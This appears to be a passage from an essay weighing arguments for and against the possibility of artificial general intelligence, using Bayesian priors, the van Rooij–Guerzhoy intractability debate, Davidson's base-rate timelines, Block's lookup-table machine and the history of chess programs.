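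Landgrebe and Smith's argument makes predictions. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. They expected machines to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, and to keep missing puns. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the year the first edition of their book came out. Rapaport remarks that it arguably does produce appropriate responses, although he denies that it understands them. A chatbot can do this without predicting what a particular speaker will say next, because it only needs a reply that the speaker would accept. This casts doubt on the second step of their argument and on their claim that language offers no adequate training data. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that chatbots are not reliable enough to replace people in complex surroundings. That may be true, but results can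 settle it, because it is a claim about how good such systems will get.

### Learning human behaviour from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that finding a program with human-like behaviour by learning from data would take an impossible amount of time and data. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that such a program exists.

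Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the input. For an input of 100 binary digits, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, and each extra digit of input doubles that number. An intractable problem may be solvable when the input is tiny, but as the input grows, it soon takes too long for any computer to finish.

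The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Each situation s that a person might be in is a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour b is another string. For every situation there is a set Bₛ of behaviours that a person might show in it, out of a larger set B of all possible behaviours. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples of situations and human responses as she likes from a distribution D, which is a pattern of how often each pair occurs. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

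Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

where the situation s comes from D. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 10, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program must beat that by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. She doesn't even have to manage this every time. It is enough if she succeeds with a probability δ(n) that may shrink in the same gradual way.

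Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately make the imagined engineer's job easy. Her data contain no errors, she can sample them without bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The standard of success is very low, and a program that meets it is certain to exist. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, real engineers must face a harder one.

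The proof is a reduction, which means that it uses a solution to one problem to solve another. The other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can draw pairs (x, y) from a distribution, where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit. There is a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does better than a coin toss by more than a minute amount. The task is to say which. It looks easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. Like nearly all results of this type, his depends on an assumption about the class of problems known as NP that most computer scientists believe and nobody has proved. The reduction then goes like this:

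1. Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method.
2. Give it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, with K equal to k.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. If not, answer that none does.

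If a perfect predictor exists, the method will almost certainly find a better-than-chance predictor in one of the attempts; otherwise there is none to find. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Hirahara showed that this is impossible, so the efficient learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that the systems engineers do build are "decoys".

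Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the fault in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that an efficient program could generate, and most of those look nothing like human behaviour. A method could learn very well from people and still fail on these samples, in which case the reduction does not work. The proof therefore does not establish the theorem for human behaviour. It does work if the theorem is about every such distribution, but then it shows only that no method can efficiently learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

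To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing in the proof depends on where the samples come from, so it would also show that no program can learn to label these photographs, which programs have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is trivial.

The underlying issue is that a problem can be hard in the worst case without being hard in the case at hand. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives an older example. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete, and so presumably intractable, to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. Their result applies to the hardest sets of examples, but the sets that come up in practice need not all be hard, and engineers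 routinely train far larger networks.

Guerzhoy considers a few ways to repair the proof. One is to stress, as van Rooij has, that the distribution is not wholly arbitrary, since an efficient process must be able to generate it. But this still allows distributions that scramble their inputs like a cryptographic code, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything so hard to learn. Another is to say that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the output of every possible program. Guerzhoy answers that learning may be much easier if the data include the written working, and that the problem becomes artificial if they don't. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but that has no bearing on AGI. Also, code probably already exists for the algorithms that people do carry out.

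A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. A method whose bias suits its data can learn things that a blind search never would. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody knows of a bias suited to general intelligence and that none may exist. He does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable.

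His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's task easier in several ways, but they also made it harder by letting the distribution be almost anything, so they can't infer that real engineers face a harder task than hers.

An AI system's performance can refute the claim that the theorem describes learning from people, though not the theorem itself. If that claim were true, then in situations of realistic complexity no feasible amount of training would produce a program that behaves like a human even slightly more often than blind guessing would. Yet chatbots routinely give sensible answers to everyday questions, which picking letters at random would almost never produce. Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate this objection, saying that AI systems look human-like only in lenient tests and that anyone who finds one very human-like has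 not tested it critically enough. Stricter tests do reveal failures that lenient ones miss, but frequent failure on a strict test shows only that a system is not equal to a person. The theorem, applied to learning from people, implies that the system is hardly better than chance.

The theorem describes what happens as situations get longer without limit, so success at any particular length does not contradict it. A defender could make this point, but it also means that the theorem is compatible with a machine that matches people in every situation short enough to fit within a human lifetime.

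### The brain and the universal computer

People who are nearly certain that computers can be generally intelligent usually argue from the brain. Humans are generally intelligent because of their brains, which are physical objects. If a computer can simulate any physical object as closely as necessary, it can simulate a brain, and a simulation that does everything a brain does would be generally intelligent.

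Each step has opponents. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul will deny that the brain is responsible. Penrose accepts that it is, but denies that a computer can simulate it. Searle accepts that a computer can simulate the brain, but denies that the simulation would think, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, answers that some simulations actually do what they simulate. A computer that composes in the style of Bach, for example, is writing music, whether good or bad. If AGI means being able to do certain things, thinking is surely more like composing music than like rain, but if it also means understanding them, the question is as open as it was in the Chinese room.

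The physicist David Deutsch provided the main support for the claim that a computer can simulate a brain. In 1936, Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine given that machine's program. Deutsch extended the idea to physics in 1985, arguing that the laws of quantum theory allow a universal computer that can simulate any finite physical system. His computer was a quantum one, but an ordinary computer can do the same calculations, though perhaps far more slowly. In a 2012 essay, "Creative Blocks", he concluded that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can reproduce anything a brain does, to any level of detail.

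The argument from universality assumes that the laws of physics are computable, as all the well-tested ones appear to be. It doesn't specify how much time and memory a computer would need. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. In 2012, Deutsch thought that the field had made no progress toward AGI and would make none until somebody worked out how minds create new explanations. He was sure that a computer could be generally intelligent and equally sure that no existing approach would get there. These views are consistent, so a machine's failure cannot count against the argument. A discovery in physics could weaken it by showing that brains depend on a process that no computer can simulate.

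Rapaport makes the weaker claim that nobody knows of a logical or mathematical reason why AI should not succeed. He treats AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable. Since computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable. The model for such a proof is Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem. Suppose a program could tell, for every program, whether it would eventually stop. A programmer could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and then runs forever if it would and stops if it wouldn't. Run on its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so no program can tell whether every program would stop. According to Rapaport, no argument against AI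 has been as generally accepted as Turing's proof.

Rapaport seems to be right about that, but the question remains open, because many mathematical conjectures are false even though no one has disproved them. He also deliberately sets physical limits aside. Even a valid version of the intractability theorem would not meet his standard, because an intractable problem is still computable. But if a program would take longer to discover than the sun will last, its existence gives little reason to expect that anyone will ever build an AGI.

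### Disbelief without an argument

Most people who doubt that computers can think have probably never read Lucas or Searle. In 1950, Turing suggested where such doubts come from. He listed things that people said no machine could do, such as being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. People rarely gave reasons for these claims, and he believed that most of them came from induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each of which serves one narrow purpose and is useless for a slightly different one, and naturally concludes that machines must be like that.

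Turing thought this a poor induction because the sample was so limited. In the same way, English children who have only met English speakers may decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also thought the machines people knew did so little because they had very little memory. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were rare.

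Doubts of this sort come from experience rather than a priori argument, so experience can change them. Someone who thinks machines are rigid because every machine so far has been rigid should reconsider after seeing one that isn't, much as Ben does after a pass on the harder test. Optimists' reasoning has the same weakness when they conclude that programs will pass every test because they have watched them pass one after another, since this also generalizes from the cases that happened to come up.

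Here are the arguments with the claims they bear on:

| Argument | Claim it bears on | Could a machine's performance count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas, from Gödel's theorem | No digital computer can be generally intelligent, if that includes seeing the truth of its own Gödel sentence | No. A machine could outdo people in nearly everything |
| Penrose, from Gödel's theorem | No digital computer can be | Yes, if no interrogation, however long, could tell it from a person |
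| Searle's Chinese room | No digital computer can be merely by running a program, if general intelligence includes understanding | No. He grants perfect behaviour |
| Dreyfus on skill | No program made of hand-written rules can be, which is not among the four claims | Yes, but only the performance of such a program. His later doubt about networks without bodies is also testable |
| Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems | No digital computer can be | Yes, for instance by coping with open-ended conversation and work |
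| Van Rooij and colleagues on intractability | No system that learns from human behaviour can be, in practice. This covers language models and many other neural networks | Yes, as applied to people. The mathematics itself is not open to such a test |
| The brain and universality (Deutsch) | Some computer could be | No. Only a discovery about physics or the brain could |
| Rapaport on computability | Nobody has shown that no digital computer can be | No. Only a proof could |
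| Induction from familiar machines | Usually that no digital computer can be | Yes, easily |

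## How strong a prior can reasonably be

Carla's prior of 0.001 was very low, but evidence could still change it. If she had given the possibility claim a prior of exactly 0, no test results could have raised it, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence. A prior of exactly 1 can't change either, since it leaves 0 for every alternative. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to keep 0 and 1 for statements that are logically true or false, such as 2 + 2 = 4. He named this Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to consider that they might be mistaken. Lindley wanted people to leave a little probability, perhaps one in a million, even for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise they would not change their minds even if astronauts brought back samples of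 the cheese.

A prior of 0 can also leave a person with no answer. Suppose Carla is certain that computers can't be generally intelligent, and equally certain that only a generally intelligent system could pass a particular test. Then a computer passes. Whether or not computers can be generally intelligent, her prior multiplied by the likelihood is 0. The sum of these products is also 0, so Bayes's rule requires dividing 0 by 0.

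She could keep her prior of 0 if "no computer can be generally intelligent" were a logical truth. She could make it one by defining intelligence to exclude anything a machine does, but that would only settle how she uses the word. Otherwise she needs a proof, and the known arguments are only partly mathematical. Gödel's theorem is a logical truth, but Lucas's argument also assumes that human mathematicians are free of the limits the theorem puts on machines, which is a claim about people. The intractability argument also depends on a factual claim, about how hard human behaviour is to learn. The argument from the brain to the possibility of AGI depends on physics, so it can't justify a prior of 1 either.

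### When the argument may be wrong

Carla might still be very sure of her argument, and want a prior very close to 0. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), an argument for a conclusion only gives its probability if the argument is sound. They were writing about catastrophes that experts had calculated to be extremely unlikely, but the point is general. With C for a claim and S for "the argument is sound":

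P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S)

Let C be the possibility claim, and suppose that Carla is 99% sure of a proof that C is false. If the proof is sound, the probability of C is 0. If the proof fails, she would be undecided, at 0.5. Then P(C) = 0 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. She can't go lower unless she is surer of the proof or has some other reason to doubt computers. To justify her original 0.001 from the proof alone, she would have to be 99.8% sure of it, which means expecting only one in 500 equally convincing arguments to be wrong.

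The difference between a prior of 0.001 and one of 0.005 matters once evidence comes in. A pass on Ben's harder test raises the probability of the system claim to just under 1% from the lower prior and to about 4% from the higher one. Passes on two such tests with unrelated weaknesses raise it to 45% and 80%, respectively. A pass on the first test also lowers Carla's confidence in the proof from 99% to about 95%, because a computer had only one chance in a hundred of passing if the proof is sound.

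It is hard to say how confident anyone should be in an argument, but 99% seems generous for a philosophical one. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flaws never lead to a retraction. There is no comparable estimate for philosophy, where retractions are rare, but the poor reception of Lucas's argument among logicians is a reason for caution.

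Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws in an argument's background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculations. Multiplying the probabilities that each part is sound gives the probability that the whole argument is sound, where the model's probability assumes that the theory is adequate. Suppose Carla assigns 0.99 to the theorem that a proof relies on, 0.9 to the way the proof applies it to human behaviour, and 0.99 to the intermediate steps. The product is 0.88, and if she would be undecided were the argument unsound, she assigns about 0.06 to the possibility claim. Most of her doubt comes from the application to human behaviour, which is where Guerzhoy found the fault in the intractability proof.

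Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One analysis of whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth took around 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that part of the safety case relied on the Earth having survived so far, which any surviving observer would find no matter how high the risk was.

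Several independent arguments can support a stronger prior than one can. If Carla finds three impossibility arguments, gives each a 20% chance of being sound, and thinks that they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Her probability for the possibility claim would then be about 0.26, again assuming that she would be undecided without them. But Lucas's and Penrose's arguments depend on much the same assumptions, so counting them separately would exaggerate the case against possibility.

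The limit applies to believers too. Someone who is 95% sure of the argument from universality, and undecided if it fails, should give the claim that AGI is possible a probability of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.975. The argument assumes that the laws of physics are computable, and physicists have missed something important before. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he didn't know that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth.

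People who see some merit on both sides can combine the arguments by giving each side a probability of being sound. These probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, because arguments with opposite conclusions can't both be sound. For example, someone might give the universality argument a 60% chance of being sound and the impossibility arguments a combined 10%. If they think the possibility claim is equally likely to be true or false in the remaining 30% of cases, they should give it a probability of 60% + 15%, or 75%.

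### Objections to the limit

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), makes the same point with an election. A model built from polls gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Alexander would be much less confident than that, even with no other information, because the chance of a bug or a mix-up of the candidates' names is far higher than one in a billion.

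One objection is that the error could lie in either direction, so the true figure might just as well be more extreme. Alexander replies that if an argument is flawed, people should move back toward what they would have thought without it. If someone hallucinated an angel giving the incumbent those same odds, nobody would accept them because they were as likely to be too low as too high. So an argument Carla trusts at 99% can lower her probability by at most a factor of a hundred from wherever it was before. She can get from 0.5 to 0.005, or to 0.0001 if she started at 0.01 for other reasons.

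Lotteries seem to be a counterexample. A ticket in a lottery with a billion players has a one in a billion chance of winning, and doubts about how lotteries work don't raise it much. Alexander answers that one in a billion is the starting point, because nobody has a reason to favour one ticket over the others. If the lottery is fixed, it is no more likely to be fixed for one player than for any other.

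This suggests that very low priors are more reasonable for the system claim than for the possibility claim. A program picked at random from all the world's computers is one of a vast number of similar alternatives, and even one in a billion may be too high a prior for it. The possibility claim has only one alternative, that no computer can be generally intelligent, so a tiny prior for it needs an argument. The number of alternatives also limits how far people can take Alexander's advice. Someone who invents a detailed story about the future can't demand a 1% probability for it merely because the listener might be wrong, since countless other stories have an equal claim.

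The formula might be wrong, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge of their own paper. Suppose Carla thinks it 90% likely that they are wrong and that her probability should stay at 0. The 10% chance that they are right still gives her a probability of 0.1 × 0.005, or one in 2,000.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Carla might judge her argument partly by how similar arguments have turned out. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) tried to judge several well-known predictions by what people knew at the time. In 1955, the organisers of the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as using language and forming concepts. The organisers included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Marvin Minsky,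 who had already worked with neural networks. They had a sensible plan and more relevant experience than almost anyone else. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that their estimate, though badly wrong, would have seemed the most reliable one available.

Ten years later Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He predicted that early successes would lead to big promises and then disappointment, and that programs would struggle with ambiguity and context. Armstrong and colleagues think he was largely right, though people in 1965 had good reasons to dismiss him. But he also suggested that computers might be near their limit, and that nobody could work directly toward building intelligent ones. Researchers eventually found methods for much of what he thought was out of reach, so he was wrong to treat the difficulties of his time as a boundary.

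Armstrong and colleagues even extract predictions from Searle, although he put no limit on what a computer could do. His paper suggests that the hand-written symbolic programs of 1980 would not lead to real AI, that philosophical work on how symbols get their meaning could help designers, and that a project using brain-like parts would do better than one copying only what a mind does. Armstrong and colleagues count the first two as correct because researchers moved away from symbolic programs. That is convincing evidence for the first but weak evidence for the second, since the move doesn't show that philosophy helped. They considered the third too early to judge, and it is still unclear, since today's neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain but run on ordinary chips.

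The failure of past "computers can't" claims may be a weaker reason to distrust the next one than it seems. A reader commenting on *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the Dreyfus study, pointed out that one machine can refute the claim that computers will never do something, but no number of failures can refute the claim that some computer will do it one day. A list of refuted predictions can therefore include false claims of impossibility but not false claims of possibility.

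The record of refuted impossibility claims is still informative. If someone listed twenty old impossibility claims about computers and found that machines had refuted twelve, at least 60% of them would be false, and it would be hard to be 99% sure of another claim of the same kind. But the next claim may be of a different kind. Many of the refuted claims were about a single task, such as playing good chess, not general intelligence. Some impossibility claims have excellent records. Turing's proof about the halting problem has stood since 1936, and every attempt at a perpetual motion machine has failed, as the conservation of energy predicts. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who declared that there would never be a bigger plane than one that held ten people. The case for trusting Landgrebe and Smith depends on whether their claim about complex systems is more like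 a tested law or the engineer's remark.

Optimists can be shown to be wrong only if they give a date, and many did. Armstrong and colleagues examined 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. The timelines seemed little better than random guesses. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast, and those that had already failed followed the same pattern. Research on expertise would suggest this result, because experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and predicting AI involves neither repetition nor quick feedback.

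Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for confident forecasts, did better. In 1999 he made many predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers later assessed some of these and judged 42% of them true or weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues find this impressive for such specific predictions. They are less impressed by his own assessments, one of which gave him 102 out of 108.

These failed predictions are only weak evidence against the claim that human-level AI is possible, since someone who wrongly expected it by 1980 could still be right that it can exist. They are a better reason to doubt confident claims that it is coming soon, just as Dreyfus's mistakes are a reason to doubt confident claims to have found the limit of AI.

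### Priors from base rates

Another way to choose a prior is to ask how often similar things have happened. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried this for the arrival date of AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked what that person should have expected in 2021.

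The simplest method is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then uses the share of successes as the probability of success on the next try. After 64 years without AGI, this gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, the same rule implies that the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten.

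Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower starting probability, based on reference classes, which are groups of past cases that seem relevantly similar. His classes included ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. He also looked at how long mathematicians had taken to settle famous conjectures. He considered a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100 reasonable, and used 1/300 as his central figure. In his preferred version of the model, each failed year adds 1 to the denominator. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance by the end of 2036 is about 4%. Starting from 1/1000 gives about 1%, and starting from 1/100 gives 9%.

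Measuring effort in researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years raised the central figure to 8% or 15%. Combining the methods, Davidson arrived at 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He called many of the inputs highly subjective. The figure left out everything people knew about what AI systems could do, so even in 2021 it was not meant as a full forecast. Someone choosing a prior today could use the method, but would have to take much more into account to reach a current probability.

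The input most relevant to the possibility claim is the initial probability that AGI is impossible, which Davidson set by intuition at 10% in his central case and 20% in his most cautious one. Decades without success barely change this probability. If AGI is possible and has a starting chance of 1/300 per year, the probability of 64 years in a row without success is still 82%, so those years raise the 10% only to about 12%.

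The first reference class also includes only technologies that turned out to be feasible. It may be a good guide to how long AGI will take if AGI is possible, but it can't show that AGI is possible. A fair class for that question would have to include things people tried and failed to build because the laws of physics forbid them. Optimists might choose a class of things that nature did first and engineers did later, such as flight, while sceptics might choose perpetual motion. Deciding between them means deciding whether a brain is to a computer as a bird is to a plane. The arguments about universality and complex systems were already about that question, so base rates can't replace them.

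Others objected to the method itself. One comment under the LessWrong version of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called it useless because the "first trial" of building AGI is not a clear event with a sensible probability. Davidson argued in his report that the trials are a convenient way to generate a spread of probabilities over how much effort AGI will need, and that this spread may be reasonable even if nobody ever ran a trial. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed checking whether the same prior works for other technologies in the same classes, perhaps including mind reading and reliable forecasts more than ten years ahead. Anyone who accepts the probability for AGI but finds it absurd for mind reading is relying on something besides the reference class, and should say what it is.

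### Whether to use a number at all

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper think it is a mistake to look for the right prior at all. According to Popper, people guess at theories rather than derive them from observations, and then use observations and criticism to eliminate the wrong guesses. A black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, but another white swan doesn't make the theory more probable. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) applies this view to AI, following Popper and Deutsch. Its main target is the idea that a machine could create new explanations by adjusting probabilities to fit data, but if Popper was right, it was also a mistake for Ben to calculate probabilities.

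The podcaster Brett Hall argues that "all swans are white" means the same as "everything that isn't white isn't a swan". So if seeing a white swan makes the first statement more probable, seeing a red pen makes the second more probable, and therefore the first as well. Hall thinks this is absurd. A Bayesian can answer that a red pen, picked at random from everything that isn't white, is evidence, but that its Bayes factor is only minutely above 1 because hardly any of those things would be swans even if some swans weren't white.

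Popper also argued that a universal law has a probability of 0 in an infinite universe, because it makes infinitely many claims and any one could be false. "No computer can be generally intelligent" is such a law, since there are infinitely many possible programs. But its claims about these programs are not independent, so someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a deep reason why no program could work can give the whole law a probability of 10%. Cromwell's rule also advises against assigning a probability of 0 to anything logically possible.

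The Popperian view is awkward for Deutsch. The sceptic's claim that no computer can be generally intelligent is the kind Popper recommended, since a single machine could refute it, while no observation could refute Deutsch's claim that some computer can be. Deutsch avoids this problem by deriving his claim from physics, which experiments can test. He compares expecting current methods to produce AGI with expecting skyscrapers to fly if people build them tall enough.

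Popperians are right that a probability can't replace an explanation, and Carla would learn more by finding the flaw in her proof than by adjusting her prior. But Popperians also have to decide what to do before the question is settled. Velthoven and Marcus say that governments will find it hard to defend funding for AGI projects while a key ingredient is missing. That is good advice only if the projects are unlikely to succeed without that ingredient, which is a judgement of probability even if no one gives a number.

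Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in "Against strong Bayesianism" (2020). He argued that an ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power is a poor model for reasoners with limited resources. Much of their work is coming up with good hypotheses and concepts, and Bayes's rule doesn't help with that. For example, none of the three rows in Ben's table covered the possibility that general intelligence isn't a single thing that a system either has or lacks. Ben could add a fourth row for whatever he hasn't thought of, as the murder example reserved 8% for other explanations. This only partly solves the problem, because he would then have to say how likely a pass is under a hypothesis he can't describe.

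In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can work from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory, but neither exists for that question, so they concluded that the estimates were personal judgements that looked more precise than they were. They also doubted that success with ordinary forecasts shows any skill at predicting unprecedented events. Most of these criticisms apply to the claim that artificial general intelligence is possible, which will be settled at most once.

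*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers by comparing AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgements, but people who have to make a choice have nothing better to work with. This is a good reason to use rough numbers when deciding whether to launch a shuttle. It is less clear that someone with no decision to make needs a probability that computers can be generally intelligent. For that person, the main benefit of a number may be that it exposes mistakes, such as being 99% sure of a proof and 99.99% sure of its conclusion with no other reason to believe it.

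People who distrust a single number can use a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Dan thinks any prior from 0.2 to 0.8 is defensible for the possibility claim, so he applies Bayes's rule to every number in that range. Ben's easier test had a factor of 1.2 for this claim, so a pass moves the range only to between 0.23 and 0.83. The harder test had a factor of 9.9, so a pass moves it to between 0.71 and 0.98. After a pass on the harder test, Dan can say the claim is probably true without having to choose a single prior.

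Ranges have their own problems. Dan has to explain why his starts at 0.2 and not 0.15, and if the two ends lead to different decisions, he needs another rule to choose between them. He also can't express complete ignorance with a range from 0 to 1. Even if he excludes 0 and 1, as Lindley advised, the range will always include a prior so low that the evidence hardly moves it and another so high that it stays near 1. His range would therefore still run from 0 to 1 after any number of passes on Ben's tests.

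## Judging whether a problem can be solved without general intelligence

Ben's two tests differed only in their false-pass rate, which is how often systems without general intelligence pass. The rate was 30% for the easier test and 1% for the harder one. A false-pass rate is easier to investigate than a prior, since people can run programs on the test and look at how the programs work.

### A machine that looks up its answers

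In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour with no intelligence at all. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

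The same trick works for any test of limited length, so no score by itself can guarantee general intelligence, and in principle a false-pass rate is never exactly 0.

One objection is that Block's machine wouldn't fit in the universe. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumes that an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly.

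That is a fair reply for his purpose, but someone estimating a false-pass rate wants to know about existing machines, for which size matters a great deal. A program with a trillion stored numbers that talks sensibly for an hour about anything can't be looking up whole conversations, so it must have some way of producing replies that nobody stored. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern go further in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), where they say it is highly unlikely that any system without understanding could produce such complex behaviour and still fit in the universe.

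The arithmetic rules out only a complete table, and there are many methods between a complete table and general intelligence. Block mentions a few ways to shrink his machine, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or imitating someone who is bored and barely listening. A table is also easy to build if the test is short and the questions are known in advance. For example, the answers to a 500-question multiple-choice exam take up less space than a photograph.

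### Problems that resisted for a long time

Researchers sometimes call a problem "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would be as hard as building a generally intelligent machine. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", but computer scientists call a problem NP-complete only after proving that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a whole class of other problems. Nobody has such a proof for an AI-complete problem. People usually apply the label because a task seems to require many kinds of knowledge and many attempts at it have failed.

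Translation was an early candidate for a problem that requires general intelligence. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that a program can't translate "the box was in the pen" correctly unless it knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. He thought it was hopeless to try to give a machine all the knowledge of this kind it would need. Translation programs kept making such mistakes for decades, but they became useful to millions of people long before anyone suggested they were generally intelligent.

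Years of failed attempts are some evidence that a problem has no narrow solution. Suppose Ben thinks it equally likely that one exists and that none does, and that researchers would have a 5% chance of finding it in any given year if it exists. After 20 years without success, the probability that it exists falls from 50% to 26%. But this calculation assumes that the chance of success is the same every year. If the solution needs a computer a thousand times faster than any that existed in those 20 years, the failures are no evidence against its existence. They show that nobody could solve the problem narrowly with the machines and data of the time, and better machines or data could change that quite suddenly.

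Playing chess well once seemed to some researchers to require general intelligence. In 1950 Claude Shannon expected that a program that examined every line of play to a fixed depth would be slow and weak. He preferred one that looked only at promising moves, as good players do. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, suggested in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might even say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

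In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, though it could not talk about poetry or even play draughts. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second on specially built chips. It followed lines of play for a number of moves, skipping those that could not affect its choice, and scored the position at the end of each with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It then chose the move that led to the highest score, assuming both sides played their best.

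Hofstadter was right that strong human players don't work like this, and the programs he knew were much weaker than the best of them. But he was wrong to infer that a machine would have to play the way people do. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, warn against this inference in general. They also point out that most people are not good at chess and are no less intelligent for it. They thought it made more sense to test general intelligence with something that nearly everybody can do.

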